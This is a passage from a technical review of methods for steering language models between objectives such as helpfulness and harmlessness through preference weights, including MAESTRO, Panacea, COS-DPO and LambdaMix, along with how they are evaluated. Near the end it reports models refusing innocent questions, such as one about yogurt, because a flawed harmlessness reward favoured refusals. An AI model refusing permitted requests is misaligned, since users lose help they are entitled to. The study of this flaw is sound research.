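The calculated weight for objective k is exp(r_k/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all objectives, with τ = 0.5. A response with rewards of 1 and 0.5 gets weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights describe how the response scored, so they are closer to a target than to an exchange rate between rewards. They also depend on the reward models' scales, so if one reward model always gives higher scores, its objective always gets more weight. After training, the user supplies the weights and MEAL no longer needs the small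 network.

MEAL uses a small layer to give the model the weights, instead of writing them in the prompt like the other methods in this section. The layer turns the weights into a vector and adds it to the language model's final internal state, just before the model calculates the probability of each token. The vector is the same for every prompt and every position, so changing the weights raises or lowers the scores of the same tokens everywhere. This could make "sorry" more likely, for example, but not only for dangerous questions. The rest of the response can still adapt, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

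MEAL still had the outermost front on most pairs of objectives, compared with rewarded soups, RiC and PARM. The tests used Qwen3-0.6B for summaries and Qwen3-4B for dialogue, and scored the outputs with the same reward models used in training. A separate test compared sources of training weights. The small network did best, and weights calculated directly from the rewards did worse than random ones, so relabelling responses by their scores was not enough on its own.

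### Why the distribution of training weights matters

Most of these methods draw their training weights from a distribution that the developer fixes in advance. The usual choice is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which generates non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its concentration, α, sets whether the draws tend to be lopsided or balanced. With two objectives, the probability density at a weight of w is proportional to (w(1 − w))^(α−1), which gives these shares:

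| Concentration α | Both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 | One weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 30% |
| 1 (uniform) | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.2% |

Gupta and colleagues got the best results with α = 1.0 on dialogue and α = 0.7 on summaries. A low α on dialogue produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, while a high α on summaries produced a model that wrote much the same summary whatever the weights.

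Both failures make sense. If nearly all the training weights are lopsided, the model trains on few examples that require compromise. If nearly all are balanced, the preferred response seldom changes from one weighting to another, so the model loses little by ignoring the weights. This doesn't predict which failure a given task will produce, so a developer has to find a good α by trial and error.

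Training on a fixed distribution of weights can also neglect rare ones. Suppose 10% of the weights drawn are hard to follow. A change that gains one point on the easy weights and loses one point on the hard ones raises the average by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, so training favours it.

### MAESTRO: training on the weights served worst

Lee and colleagues adjust the distribution during training instead. Their method, MAESTRO (October 2026), sets the model against an adversary that controls the Dirichlet distribution:

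max over models, min over α, of the average of w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M, with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here α has a separate entry for each objective, so the distribution can lean towards one of them. After the percentages, the prompt describes each objective in a sentence and tells the model to put higher weights first. Training starts from α = (1, …, 1), where all weightings are equally likely, and repeats these steps:

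1. **Test the current model.** Draw eight prompts, each with weights from the current distribution, and generate and score a response to each.
2. **Rate how well it served each weighting.** Replace the rewards with the soft ranks described earlier, and combine them with the weights to get a rating R.
3. **Move the distribution.** For each objective i, calculate g_i, the average over the batch of (R − average R)·(log w_i − expected log w_i). Then multiply α_i by exp(−η·g_i), with η = 0.1 for two objectives, and keep the result between 0.001 and 100.
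4. **Collect training data.** Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and generate responses.
5. **Update the model.** Estimate an advantage for each objective, combine the advantages with the weights and run PPO.

If responses with a high weight on objective i got good ratings, g_i tends to be positive and α_i falls, so later draws put less weight on that objective. Suppose a batch has only two responses, one with weights (0.9, 0.1) and a rating of 0.7, and the other with weights (0.5, 0.5) and a rating of 0.3. The update changes α from (1, 1) to (0.994, 1.016). Each step is small, which limits the effect of noise from small batches.

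A low weighted reward doesn't always mean that the model could do better. For the original replies A, B and C, the best possible totals are 9 when only harmlessness counts, 5.5 at equal weights and 8 when only helpfulness counts. Even a perfect model would score lowest near equal weights, so the adversary would keep choosing those weights. Subtracting the best achievable total at each weighting would solve this, but measuring each one would take a separate training run. Lee and colleagues did find much lower scores near equal weights than at the extremes, which they take as a sign that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts instead of collapsing onto one objective. They also describe the update in step 3 as a heuristic, because it uses ranks in place of the actual rewards.

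Lee and colleagues tested whether the adversary helps by training the same model with three fixed distributions, α = 0.5, 1 and 5, on dialogue data from Anthropic. For harmlessness and helpfulness, α = 5 was the best of the three, and MAESTRO covered about the same range of outcomes with a better trade-off at every point. For humour and helpfulness, α = 5 was the worst, and MAESTRO's front extended well beyond all three. None of the three fixed distributions worked on both pairs. Lee and colleagues plot the fronts but don't report hypervolumes for these results, so the size of MAESTRO's advantage is hard to judge.

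Models trained to follow weights in the prompt could partly follow them for new objectives. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the text of the prompt, and asked it to balance humour and helpfulness. They also tried the reverse. With the same prompts, the trained models covered a range of outcomes four to five times as wide as the starting model, whose responses barely changed with the weights.

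## Can the weights be built into the model's parameters?

A model that reads the preference weights from its prompt has to learn what "80% harmless" means, and it can learn to ignore the phrase. Another approach uses the preference weights to set some of the model's parameters directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts methods for steering a single model into these two groups, prompt-based and parameter-based conditioning, and adapts both to control the model's sensitivity to risk instead.

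### Panacea: preference weights as singular values

A LoRA adapter's correction to a matrix is a sum of pieces, each made of two vectors, u and v, and a number σ. Each piece measures how well the layer's input matches v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. The σs are called singular values if the u vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the v vectors.

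Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, reserve one piece for each objective and put the user's weight where its singular value would go. With M objectives, each adapted matrix becomes:

W = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ) + s·(w₁u_{k+1}v_{k+1}ᵀ + … + w_M u_{k+M}v_{k+M}ᵀ)

W₀ is the frozen original matrix. The first bracket is the same for every user, while the second changes with w. With k set to 8, as in all the experiments, training adjusts about 82,000 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and two objectives. A user then controls the matrix by supplying the two weights in w.

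The factor s is learned separately for each matrix. It is needed because most of the ordinary singular values ended up between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 would have dominated them. When Zhong and colleagues used a fixed factor instead, every value they tried between 1 and 0.00001 gave a much worse Pareto front.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random weight vector w.
2. Insert w into every adapted matrix.
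3. Compute each objective for the resulting model and combine the objectives using the same w. The objectives can come from RLHF, DPO or imitation of example responses, and the combination can be a weighted sum or the Chebyshev rule.
4. Update the vectors, the shared singular values and s, but not w.

The ideal point for the Chebyshev rule is easy to find with DPO, because the lowest possible loss is zero. Zhong and colleagues found the rule less suitable for RLHF, where the highest possible reward is hard to determine.

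### Why joint training changes a soup

Because the weights sum to one, Panacea's parameters at w = (0.5, 0.5) are exactly the average of its parameters at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model is therefore a rewarded soup with λ = w. Its two ends were trained differently from those of an ordinary soup, because the mixtures between them were also scored during training.

In the two-parameter example from the section on merging, the single-objective experts were at (1, 1) and (3, −1). If a developer instead chooses both ends together to maximise the average weighted sum over all weightings, the best ends are (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18). The table shows how far the weighted sum falls below the optimum.

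| Weights on r₁, r₂ | Separately trained ends | Jointly trained ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.58 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.27 | less than 0.001 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

Joint training nearly removes the shortfall at intermediate weights, but gives worse results for users who care about only one objective. Zhong and colleagues sample the extreme weightings more often, so that each objective's vectors improve performance on that objective. In this example, doing so would bring results at the extreme weightings back towards those of the single-objective experts.

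### When does Panacea recover the whole front?

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front, for almost every preference, under two assumptions:

- For every w, the model with w inserted can reach the maximum of the combined objective for that w.
- The model can represent every possible probability distribution over responses.

The second assumption makes the set of achievable outcomes convex, so every point on the front maximises some weighted sum. The first makes it possible for one set of trained parameters to be optimal at all weights at once. If training then maximises the average over random weights, the model can fall short only on a set of weights that has zero probability of being drawn. (The proof for the Chebyshev rule does not need convexity.)

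One step in Zhong and colleagues' proof of convexity needs correcting. They mix the probabilities of two policies and assume the mixture's score is the average of their scores. For RLHF and imitation, the mixture scores at least as well as the average, which is enough to show convexity. For DPO, the mixture can score worse than the average, but averaging the policies' log-probabilities instead works because the DPO loss depends on differences between log-probabilities.

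The first assumption is demanding, although Zhong and colleagues call both easy to satisfy. It requires a single straight line through parameter space to pass through an optimum at every weighting. The two-parameter example does not satisfy it, because its optima lie on a curve. A large network has many more directions to move in and may come closer to satisfying it, but the theorem does not establish how close.

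### How Panacea performed

On BeaverTails, Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with rewarded soups using two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They calculated the hypervolume from average rewards for RLHF, and from the share of test comparisons each model ranked correctly for DPO.

| Starting model and training | Panacea, weighted sum | Panacea, Chebyshev | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, RLHF | 915 | not tested | 517 |
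| Llama 2, RLHF | 840 | not tested | 519 |
| Llama 1, DPO | 0.322 | 0.317 | 0.319 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.318 |

The advantage is large with RLHF and small with DPO, where the Chebyshev version did slightly worse than the soup on Llama 1.

The way Zhong and colleagues built the soups may explain part of the gap. They averaged the experts' u vectors, singular values and v vectors separately and then multiplied the averages. If two experts have similar singular values but unrelated vectors, an even mix made this way keeps only a quarter of each expert's change, whereas averaging the full matrices would keep half. The mix also adds products of one expert's u with the other's v, which neither expert was trained to use.

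Panacea also had a better front than eleven models trained separately at evenly spaced weights, which should have been the strongest baseline. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that learning one objective helps the model learn the others. The comparison measures only rewards, not drift from the reference model, which may have been greater for Panacea.

One test used ten styles as objectives, such as humorous, formal and concise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote example responses in each style, and the models learned to imitate them. Across 715 weight vectors, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12 and the soup's was 0.01. Volume grows quickly with the number of dimensions, so the order-of-magnitude advantage that Zhong and colleagues report could reflect a much smaller difference on each objective. A ten-dimensional box has 12 times the volume of another if each side is about 28% longer. The scores were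 imitation losses, so the test does not show how much people would like the blended styles.

Adapting only the attention layers to the preference weights, only the other layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting all the layers. Adapting only the last ten layers was worse, which suggests that the preference weights should influence the computation early.

### Conditional Language Policy: choosing which parameters to mix

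In 2024, Kaiwen Wang, Kidambi and colleagues introduced Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which lets the developer choose how much of the model depends on the preference weights w. In its parameter-conditioned form, some parameters have a separate version for each objective, and the model averages these versions in the proportions w. The remaining parameters are the same for every w. Training draws w at random and maximises the reward weighted by the same w, so it optimises the averaged models directly, as Panacea does.

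Mixing every parameter gives the preference weights the most influence but requires a full copy of the model for each objective. A lighter variant mixes only the attention layers, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* says this gives steerable control with few additional parameters. CLP's prompt-conditioned form keeps the network's structure unchanged and puts the weights w in the prompt, using the same weighted reward.

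In CLP's own experiments on summarisation, mixing parameters gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups and responded more to the weights than prompting did. Prompting also depended more on the distribution from which the developer sampled the training weights. CLP found that the prompted model became more steerable as this distribution narrowed, which Lee and colleagues cite as one reason for adjusting it during training.

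### COS-DPO: training on stored comparisons

Ren and colleagues wanted a method for cases such as Amazon's product search, where the balance between relevance, diversity and business goals differs from one product category to another. COS-DPO trains one model on human comparisons for each objective, without reward models. It minimises:

average over w of [ w₁L₁(π_w) + … + w_M L_M(π_w) ]

Here L_i is the DPO loss on the comparisons for objective i, and π_w is the model when it receives the weights w. Each training step draws w from a Dirichlet distribution, gives it to the model and lowers the weighted loss. The formula doesn't divide by any weight, so COS-DPO avoids the instability that Ren and colleagues saw in MODPO. As in RACO, however, the weights apply to losses instead of rewards, which limits the influence of an extremely bad response.

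An earlier version, *HyperDPO*, presented the method in terms of hypernetworks, networks that generate another network's parameters. COS-DPO instead gives the preference weights to the model as an input. For language models, Ren and colleagues put trainable vectors in front of the prompt and use the preference weights, w, to compute a mask over them. The method therefore falls between conditioning through parameters and conditioning through the prompt, since the preference weights act on learned parameters that enter the network in the same way as a prompt.

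COS-DPO also lets a developer change β after training. If π_β is the optimal model for some w at one value of β, the optimal model at c times that value satisfies:

log π_cβ = (1 − 1/c)·log π_ref + (1/c)·log π_β + constant

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and the trained model gives the better one with probability 88%. Doubling β halves the gap in their log-probabilities and lowers this to 73%, while halving β doubles the gap and raises it to 98%. For a language model, this rule requires running both the trained model and the reference model. The rule is exact for whole responses but approximate when applied one token at a time, as with multi-objective decoding.

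A second version, Temperature-COS-DPO, uses a different β for each objective and gives these values to the model along with w. Ren and colleagues tested it only in preliminary experiments on ranking.

Ren and colleagues expect the basic method to cover the front if the model has enough capacity and the front is smooth and convex. The capacity condition is close to Panacea's first assumption, since a single network has to be optimal at every weighting.

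### LambdaMix: one adapter per objective

In LambdaMix, Karouzos and Aletras bring mixed parameters to GRPO. Each adapted matrix becomes:

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r)·(λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λ_T B_T A_T)

There are T objectives, and B_t A_t is the rank-r adapter for objective t. The constant α sets the overall scale, and with α = 128 and r = 8 the multiplier is 16. The λ_t are the preference weights. The same λ is used to mix the adapters that generate the responses and to weight the rewards used to update those adapters.

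LambdaMix gives each objective eight directions per matrix, compared with one in Panacea. It has no shared part and doesn't need one, because the weights sum to one, so any change present in every adapter applies in full at all weightings. The design comes from Pareto low-rank adapters, a 2025 method for supervised learning on several tasks.

Each of the 500 updates works as follows:

1. Choose λ and mix the adapters.
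2. Generate eight responses to each of eight prompts with the mixed model.
3. Score every response on every objective, standardise the scores and combine them using the same λ.
4. Update the adapters, with a KL penalty.

Every adapter with a non-zero weight learns from the combined score, so the helpfulness adapter also learns from harmlessness whenever the two are mixed.

Training samples fewer weightings than the phrase "any preference" might suggest. It cycles through four vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one chosen at random. All four start at an even balance and gradually move apart, and by the 40th update the first two put more than 99% of the weight on a single objective. From then on, half the updates are almost the same as training one adapter on one reward, and a quarter train the even mixture, so most other weightings rely on interpolation.

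In Karouzos and Aletras's tests of Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, interpolation worked well on average. Across eleven weightings, raising an objective's weight lowered its average score only once. Scores on single prompts can follow the weights less closely. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the model declined at a helpfulness weight of 0, explained false scarcity with a warning at 0.5, and explained price anchoring with an ethical caveat at 1. The helpfulness score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, but the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8.

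For a fixed preference, a developer can merge the mixed adapters into the base model, so generation takes no more compute than it does with the base model alone. The two adapters together have 13.2 million parameters, compared with 9 billion in the base model.

### What happens when only half of the method follows the weights?

Karouzos and Aletras tested the two roles of λ separately. They kept the architecture, initial values, data and amount of training the same, and fixed λ at (0.5, 0.5) in one or both roles during training. They then ran every trained model at the same eleven mixtures. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest average score across those mixtures.

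| What followed λ during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only the mixture or only the reward weights gave users no more control than varying neither, and slightly lowered the hypervolume. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. For mathematics, accuracy spanned 29 percentage points when both varied, 5 when only the mixture varied and 2 when only the reward weights varied.

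When only the mixture varied, training used the same even balance of rewards for every mixture. The (1, 0) and (0, 1) models therefore had the same objective, and training did not push either to specialise.

When only the reward weights varied, the even mixture generated every response. A high weight on helpfulness changed which of those responses the update favoured, but the (1, 0) mixture that a user would later select never generated a response to be scored. The result therefore suggests that a model must generate responses under the weights it is supposed to follow, because otherwise training gives no feedback on how it behaves at those weights.

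This failure is almost inevitable when the mixture is fixed at (0.5, 0.5), because under the equation the model then depends only on the sum B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Swapping the two adapters would leave every response unchanged, so training cannot teach one to be helpful and the other to be harmless. Any difference between them comes from their random initial values.

The ablation doesn't show whether generation itself is essential, because fixing the mixture changed both the model that wrote the responses and the model being updated. Panacea and COS-DPO suggest that it isn't always essential. When they train on stored comparisons, the model generates nothing during training, yet Panacea's DPO models still produced a front. In both methods, as in LambdaMix, each update uses the same weights to set the model's parameters or input and to set its goal. In online reinforcement learning, where a model learns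 from its own responses, this also means generating the responses under those weights.

Karouzos and Aletras also leave open whether the two sets of weights have to be equal. There is some reason to think they don't. In the quadratic analysis of merging, the best mixing coefficients equal the preference weights only if all rewards fall off equally sharply, and Bone Soups did better by calculating different coefficients. Joint training can compensate for some of the mismatch by moving the ends, as in the two-parameter example, but still falls short at some weightings.

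## How well do these methods follow the weights they are given?

A model follows the weights it is given if, for every weight vector w, its responses earn a weighted sum of rewards close to the highest any model could reach. Nobody knows that maximum for a real language model, so researchers use imperfect substitutes.

The original three replies score A = (8, 2), B = (5, 6) and C = (1, 9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. We can test three imaginary models at helpfulness weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The faithful model produces A, B and C in that order. The reversed model produces C, B and A. The fixed model ignores the weights and always scores (7, 7).

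| Measure | Faithful | Reversed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| Average weighted reward (higher is better) | 7.5 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Reward at the worst-served weight (higher is better) | 5.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Gap between best- and worst-served weights (lower is better) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness span (higher is better) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Reversals (lower is better) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

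**Hypervolume** is the area that the outcomes dominate. With the reference point at (0, 0), A covers a rectangle of 8 × 2 = 16. B adds the part of its rectangle above A's, 5 × (6 − 2) = 20, and C adds 1 × (9 − 6) = 3, for a total of 39. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weight produced which outcome, so the reversed model scores the same as the faithful one. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) raises the total to 309, but the area lost by removing B, the compromise, stays at 16. Removing B then lowers the hypervolume by 5% instead of 41%.

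**Average weighted reward** multiplies each outcome by the weights the user requested, which detects the reversed model. But a model that is better overall can still score highest without following the weights. If the fixed model scored (8, 8), its average would be 8, higher than the faithful model's 7.5.

**Reward at the worst-served weight** is the lowest of those weighted sums. The faithful model gets only 5.5 at equal weights, even with B, the best of the three replies there. A low value may therefore reflect a conflict between objectives rather than a failure to follow the weights.

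**Span** measures how far the scores move, not whether the outcomes are good. When Karouzos and Aletras merged two Qwen3-4B experts with independently chosen coefficients, helpfulness varied by 1.99 points, the widest span of any method on that model, but one of the 25 settings dominated all the others.

A **reversal** is a step at which raising an objective's weight lowers its average score. Eleven evenly spaced weights give ten steps, so a model whose scores varied at random would show about five reversals per objective. The number of reversals does not measure whether the steps were the right size.

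A more direct test would measure how far each model falls short of one trained separately for the same weights. Lee and colleagues use this shortfall in their theory, but they show the separately trained models only in plots, not in their tables of scores.

### MAESTRO: weights in the prompt

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO, which is given the weights in its prompt, with five other methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five random seeds. The last row shows multi-objective RLHF, run once for each of the eleven test weights.

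| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Worst-served weight | Best–worst gap | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 | 20.12 |
| Eleven separate models | plotted only | plotted only | plotted only | plotted only | 101.94 |

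MAESTRO scored best on every measure, and its Pareto front matched or exceeded that of the eleven separate models. Its lead was larger for humour and helpfulness, where it had a hypervolume of 8.87, compared with 6.98 for Bone Soups.

The eleven separate runs took about 9.3 hours each, as did the two runs used for the rewarded soup. MAESTRO saves compute because it needs only one run, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary PPO run. These totals leave out the search for good settings, which can take several more runs.

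On the third task, summarising Reddit posts, the two objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 and Bone Soups' was 1.470, a difference much smaller than MAESTRO's standard deviation of 0.111. MAESTRO came third on average weighted reward, with 0.604 against 0.670 for Panacea and 0.645 for Bone Soups. When each method was judged at the weight where it did worst, MAESTRO came fourth of five and Panacea came last. RiC had the smallest gap in results between weights. Panacea had the highest average weighted reward but the lowest hypervolume, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

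Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a lack of conflict between the two rewards. They scored the starting model's responses with both reward models and counted how often the two ranked a pair of responses the same way. Agreement was 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness, 36% to 38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for summary quality and faithfulness. Chance agreement would be 50%. When they replaced the summary reward model with another, MAESTRO produced only a single outcome, and even separately trained models had very similar results.

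Low conflict can't fully explain the collapse. Agreement was 43.6% with the first summary reward model and 43.8% with its replacement, yet the front collapsed only with the replacement. Models trained at opposite weights should also differ even when the two rewards are independent, because in the closed-form solution, putting all the weight on one reward raises it and leaves the other unchanged.

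### LambdaMix: weights in the parameters

Karouzos and Aletras judged prompts less favourably. They compared LambdaMix, which uses the weights to mix adapters, with methods they had adapted to the same training set-up. The table shows helpfulness and harmlessness for Qwen3.5-9B. The average weighted reward uses scores rescaled so that −9 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals | Average weighted reward |
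|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 and 0 | 0.910 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3 and 2 | 0.878 |
| HoE | 0.760 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 5 and 3 | 0.868 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 3 and 1 | 0.857 |
| MOC | 0.710 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 6 and 4 | 0.842 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5 and 5 | 0.830 |

LambdaMix's helpfulness score moved more than six times as far as the prompted model's. MOC and Panacea had about as many reversals as random variation would produce, so their small spans are probably noise.

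Olmo 3 7B was an exception. On that model, HoE, which routes between existing experts, had a hypervolume of 0.784 against 0.763 for LambdaMix, and a helpfulness span of 6.11 against 3.74. It also led on the mathematics task. HoE needed three training stages and 96,000 sampled responses, while LambdaMix needed one stage and 32,000 responses. The prompted model improved on the untrained Olmo but had five reversals on each objective, so it does not seem to have followed the weights.

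A wider span did not always give HoE a higher hypervolume. On the mathematics task with Qwen3.6-27B, HoE's accuracy varied by 77 percentage points and LambdaMix's by 48, but LambdaMix had the higher hypervolume (0.890 against 0.823). Much of HoE's extra range was at lower accuracies.

On the third task, rewriting comments to hide clues about the author, the standard version of LambdaMix had a lower hypervolume than nine of the baselines with Qwen3.5-9B. The version that does not normalise each reward separately had the highest hypervolume, 0.438, compared with 0.429 for HoE. Such a small lead means little on 111 test comments, particularly as Karouzos and Aletras do not report how much results vary between training runs.

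### Was LambdaMix better at following weights, or just better trained?

Part of LambdaMix's lead in hypervolume does not come from following the weights. In the ablation described in the previous section, the version with a fixed adapter mixture and fixed reward weights barely responded to the weights it was given, yet its hypervolume of 0.820 was higher than any baseline's. Its lead over the prompted model was nearly half as large as LambdaMix's.

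The comparison with separately trained models gives reason for the same doubt. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while a model trained only for equal weights scored 5.04 and 7.75. If that model was fully trained, it should not score lower on both objectives unless LambdaMix drifted further from the base model, and Karouzos and Aletras do not report drift.

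The settings suggest that the baselines needed more training. Karouzos and Aletras used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ that fell gradually over 500 updates. Their optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update, which adds up to about 0.00025 over the run. The effect of such a small movement on the model depends on the adapter's starting values.

An adapter's correction is the product BA, and B starts at zero. LambdaMix draws the starting entries of A from between −0.35 and 0.35, whereas the usual LoRA starting values in a layer with 4,096 inputs lie between −0.016 and 0.016. If the prompted model's adapter used the usual values, the same change in B would have had less than a twentieth of the effect on the model. Panacea started at an even greater disadvantage, because the factor that multiplies the user's weights began at zero. Its hypervolume of 0.691 was close to the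 untrained model's 0.685.

This makes the comparison with other methods much less reliable, but it doesn't undermine the ablation, because all of its versions shared the same starting values.

### Are prompts enough?

MAESTRO's results suggest that a model can learn to follow weights in its prompt, while the prompted model in the LambdaMix experiments barely responded to them. The two set-ups differ in nearly every respect:

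| | MAESTRO | Prompted model in the LambdaMix tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model for the main results above | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO with separately normalised rewards |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 8 |
| Position of the weights | before the question | after the question |
| Names of the objectives | "harmless", "helpful" | "pku_harmlessness", "pku_helpfulness" |
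| Explanation of the objectives | one sentence each | none |

The wording of the prompt probably affects how well a model follows the weights. When Lee and colleagues removed the explanations from MAESTRO's prompt, the model covered less of the range at extreme weights, and the Pareto front got worse, especially for humour and helpfulness. The prompted Qwen model had to learn what its labels meant from the rewards alone, and it was trained at a tenth of MAESTRO's learning rate.

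Without training, better prompts do little to make a model follow requests more accurately. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on requests to change qualities of a text such as its formality and reading difficulty. It separates two kinds of error: miscalibration, where the requested quality changes too much or too little, and side effects, where other qualities change as well. Side effects were severe in every model tested. Giving detailed instructions or using a scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly.

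The evidence therefore favours prompts combined with enough reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether this combination works better than mixed adapters. Lee and colleagues did not test LambdaMix, and Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO. A fair comparison would require training both methods on the same model and tuning the learning rate for each.

### Methods that do worse in other hands

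Both papers rely on their own versions of competing methods, and several of these did much worse than in the original work.

**Panacea.** Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea had a much larger hypervolume than rewarded soups on Llama 2 with BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues found the opposite order with the same kind of model and the same dataset. The unusual way Zhong and colleagues built their soups may explain part of the difference.

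**MOC.** He and colleagues reported that the order of MOC's outcomes matched the order of the weights perfectly. The version in the LambdaMix tests had ten reversals in twenty steps. On Qwen3-4B its hypervolume was 0.527, below the untrained model's 0.620. MOC pulls each reward towards its weight, which is at most 1, so using it with reward models that give much higher scores could easily make the language model worse.

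**Bone Soups.** Xie and colleagues used b = 0.6 as the weight on each expert's main objective. Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed at this value, so they used 0.7. Lee and colleagues also left out the final step, which moves the merged model further from the starting model, because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. This may have lowered Bone Soups' performance.

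Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the spread-out Pareto front reported for MO-ODPO, even after trying three learning rates, three distributions of training weights and two values of β.

Li and colleagues found that RiC did slightly better than HoE at some weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, but RiC had the lowest hypervolume in the MAESTRO comparison.

Methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. This may be because their inventors know which settings they need, rather than because anyone tested unfairly, but it makes small leads in either comparison hard to trust. A better front may also partly reflect more freedom to drift, since MAESTRO's own front improved on another dialogue dataset when the KL penalty coefficient β was lowered from 0.2 to 0.1 and the limit on drift was loosened.

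### Do the scores mean what their names say?

A model can follow its reward models closely without giving users what they asked for. Lee and colleagues trained and tested with helpfulness and harmlessness reward models built on GPT-2 large, which has under a billion parameters. Their humour reward came from a classifier that favours short, casual replies, and MAESTRO's prompt accordingly defined humour as being "brief and casual". A user who asked for 80% humour might therefore get a short, casual reply with no joke in it.

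To check for overfitting, the researchers rescored the existing responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO kept the outermost front on both dialogue datasets, while RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. RiC may depend so heavily on the reward models it trained with because it learns to reproduce responses that earned particular scores from them.

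The test also exposed a fault in the training rewards. On one dataset, every method produced models that refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. The original harmlessness reward model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. The problem didn't appear on BeaverTails because its prompts are mostly harmful, which also makes it unsuitable for testing whether a model refuses too much.

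Karouzos and Aletras used larger, 7-billion-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same ones for training and testing. The scores on their mathematics task are the most reliable in this respect, because a program checks both the answer and the constraints.

Most of the evidence also covers only two objectives. LambdaMix was designed and tested for two at a time, and MAESTRO covered up to three. Li and colleagues reported results for five objectives, but at only three weightings. Varying the weights of five objectives in steps of 0.1 gives 1,001 possible weightings.

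### What have people been asked to judge?

He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than reward-model scores. Few studies use human judges, and most of those that do don't have them judge whether the response matched the weights.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, argue that language models handle numbers poorly. Their method replaces numerical targets in the prompt with a marker for one of several learned utility functions, each a different rule for combining the rewards. In a blind comparison on five prompts, twelve volunteers preferred its responses to RiC's in 76.7% of 60 votes. The volunteers judged which response did better on both humour and helpfulness, so the vote can't show whether changing a weight had the intended effect. Five prompts are also too few to generalise from.

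*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a human study that tests more directly whether replies follow the given weights. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a numerical preference for helpfulness and verbosity and picked the reply that matched it better. Three workers judged each item, and the majority decided. The test is valid provided that the workers and the model interpret the numbers in the same way.

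A test of Robust Preference Selection also gives indirect evidence about how well models follow weights. The method generates responses under several preferences close to the user's, then keeps the one that scores highest under the user's own. Mao and colleagues compared this with generating the same number of responses under the user's exact preference. Using nearby preferences won up to 69% of comparisons for preferences that were rare in training. If the models had followed those rare preferences well, using slightly different ones should not have helped.

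The 24 crowdworkers in Jang and colleagues' study, discussed earlier, judged preferences that were either on or off. None of these three studies asked people to set their own weights, read the response and say whether it struck the balance they wanted.

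## What goes wrong when nobody knows the right weights?

A model can follow its weights perfectly and still balance the rewards badly if the weights are wrong. A person's weights are right when the weighted sum of the rewards ranks replies as that person would after careful thought. Developers, who look for one set of weights for a whole application, face different difficulties from users, who look for weights that suit them.

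### How developers choose weights

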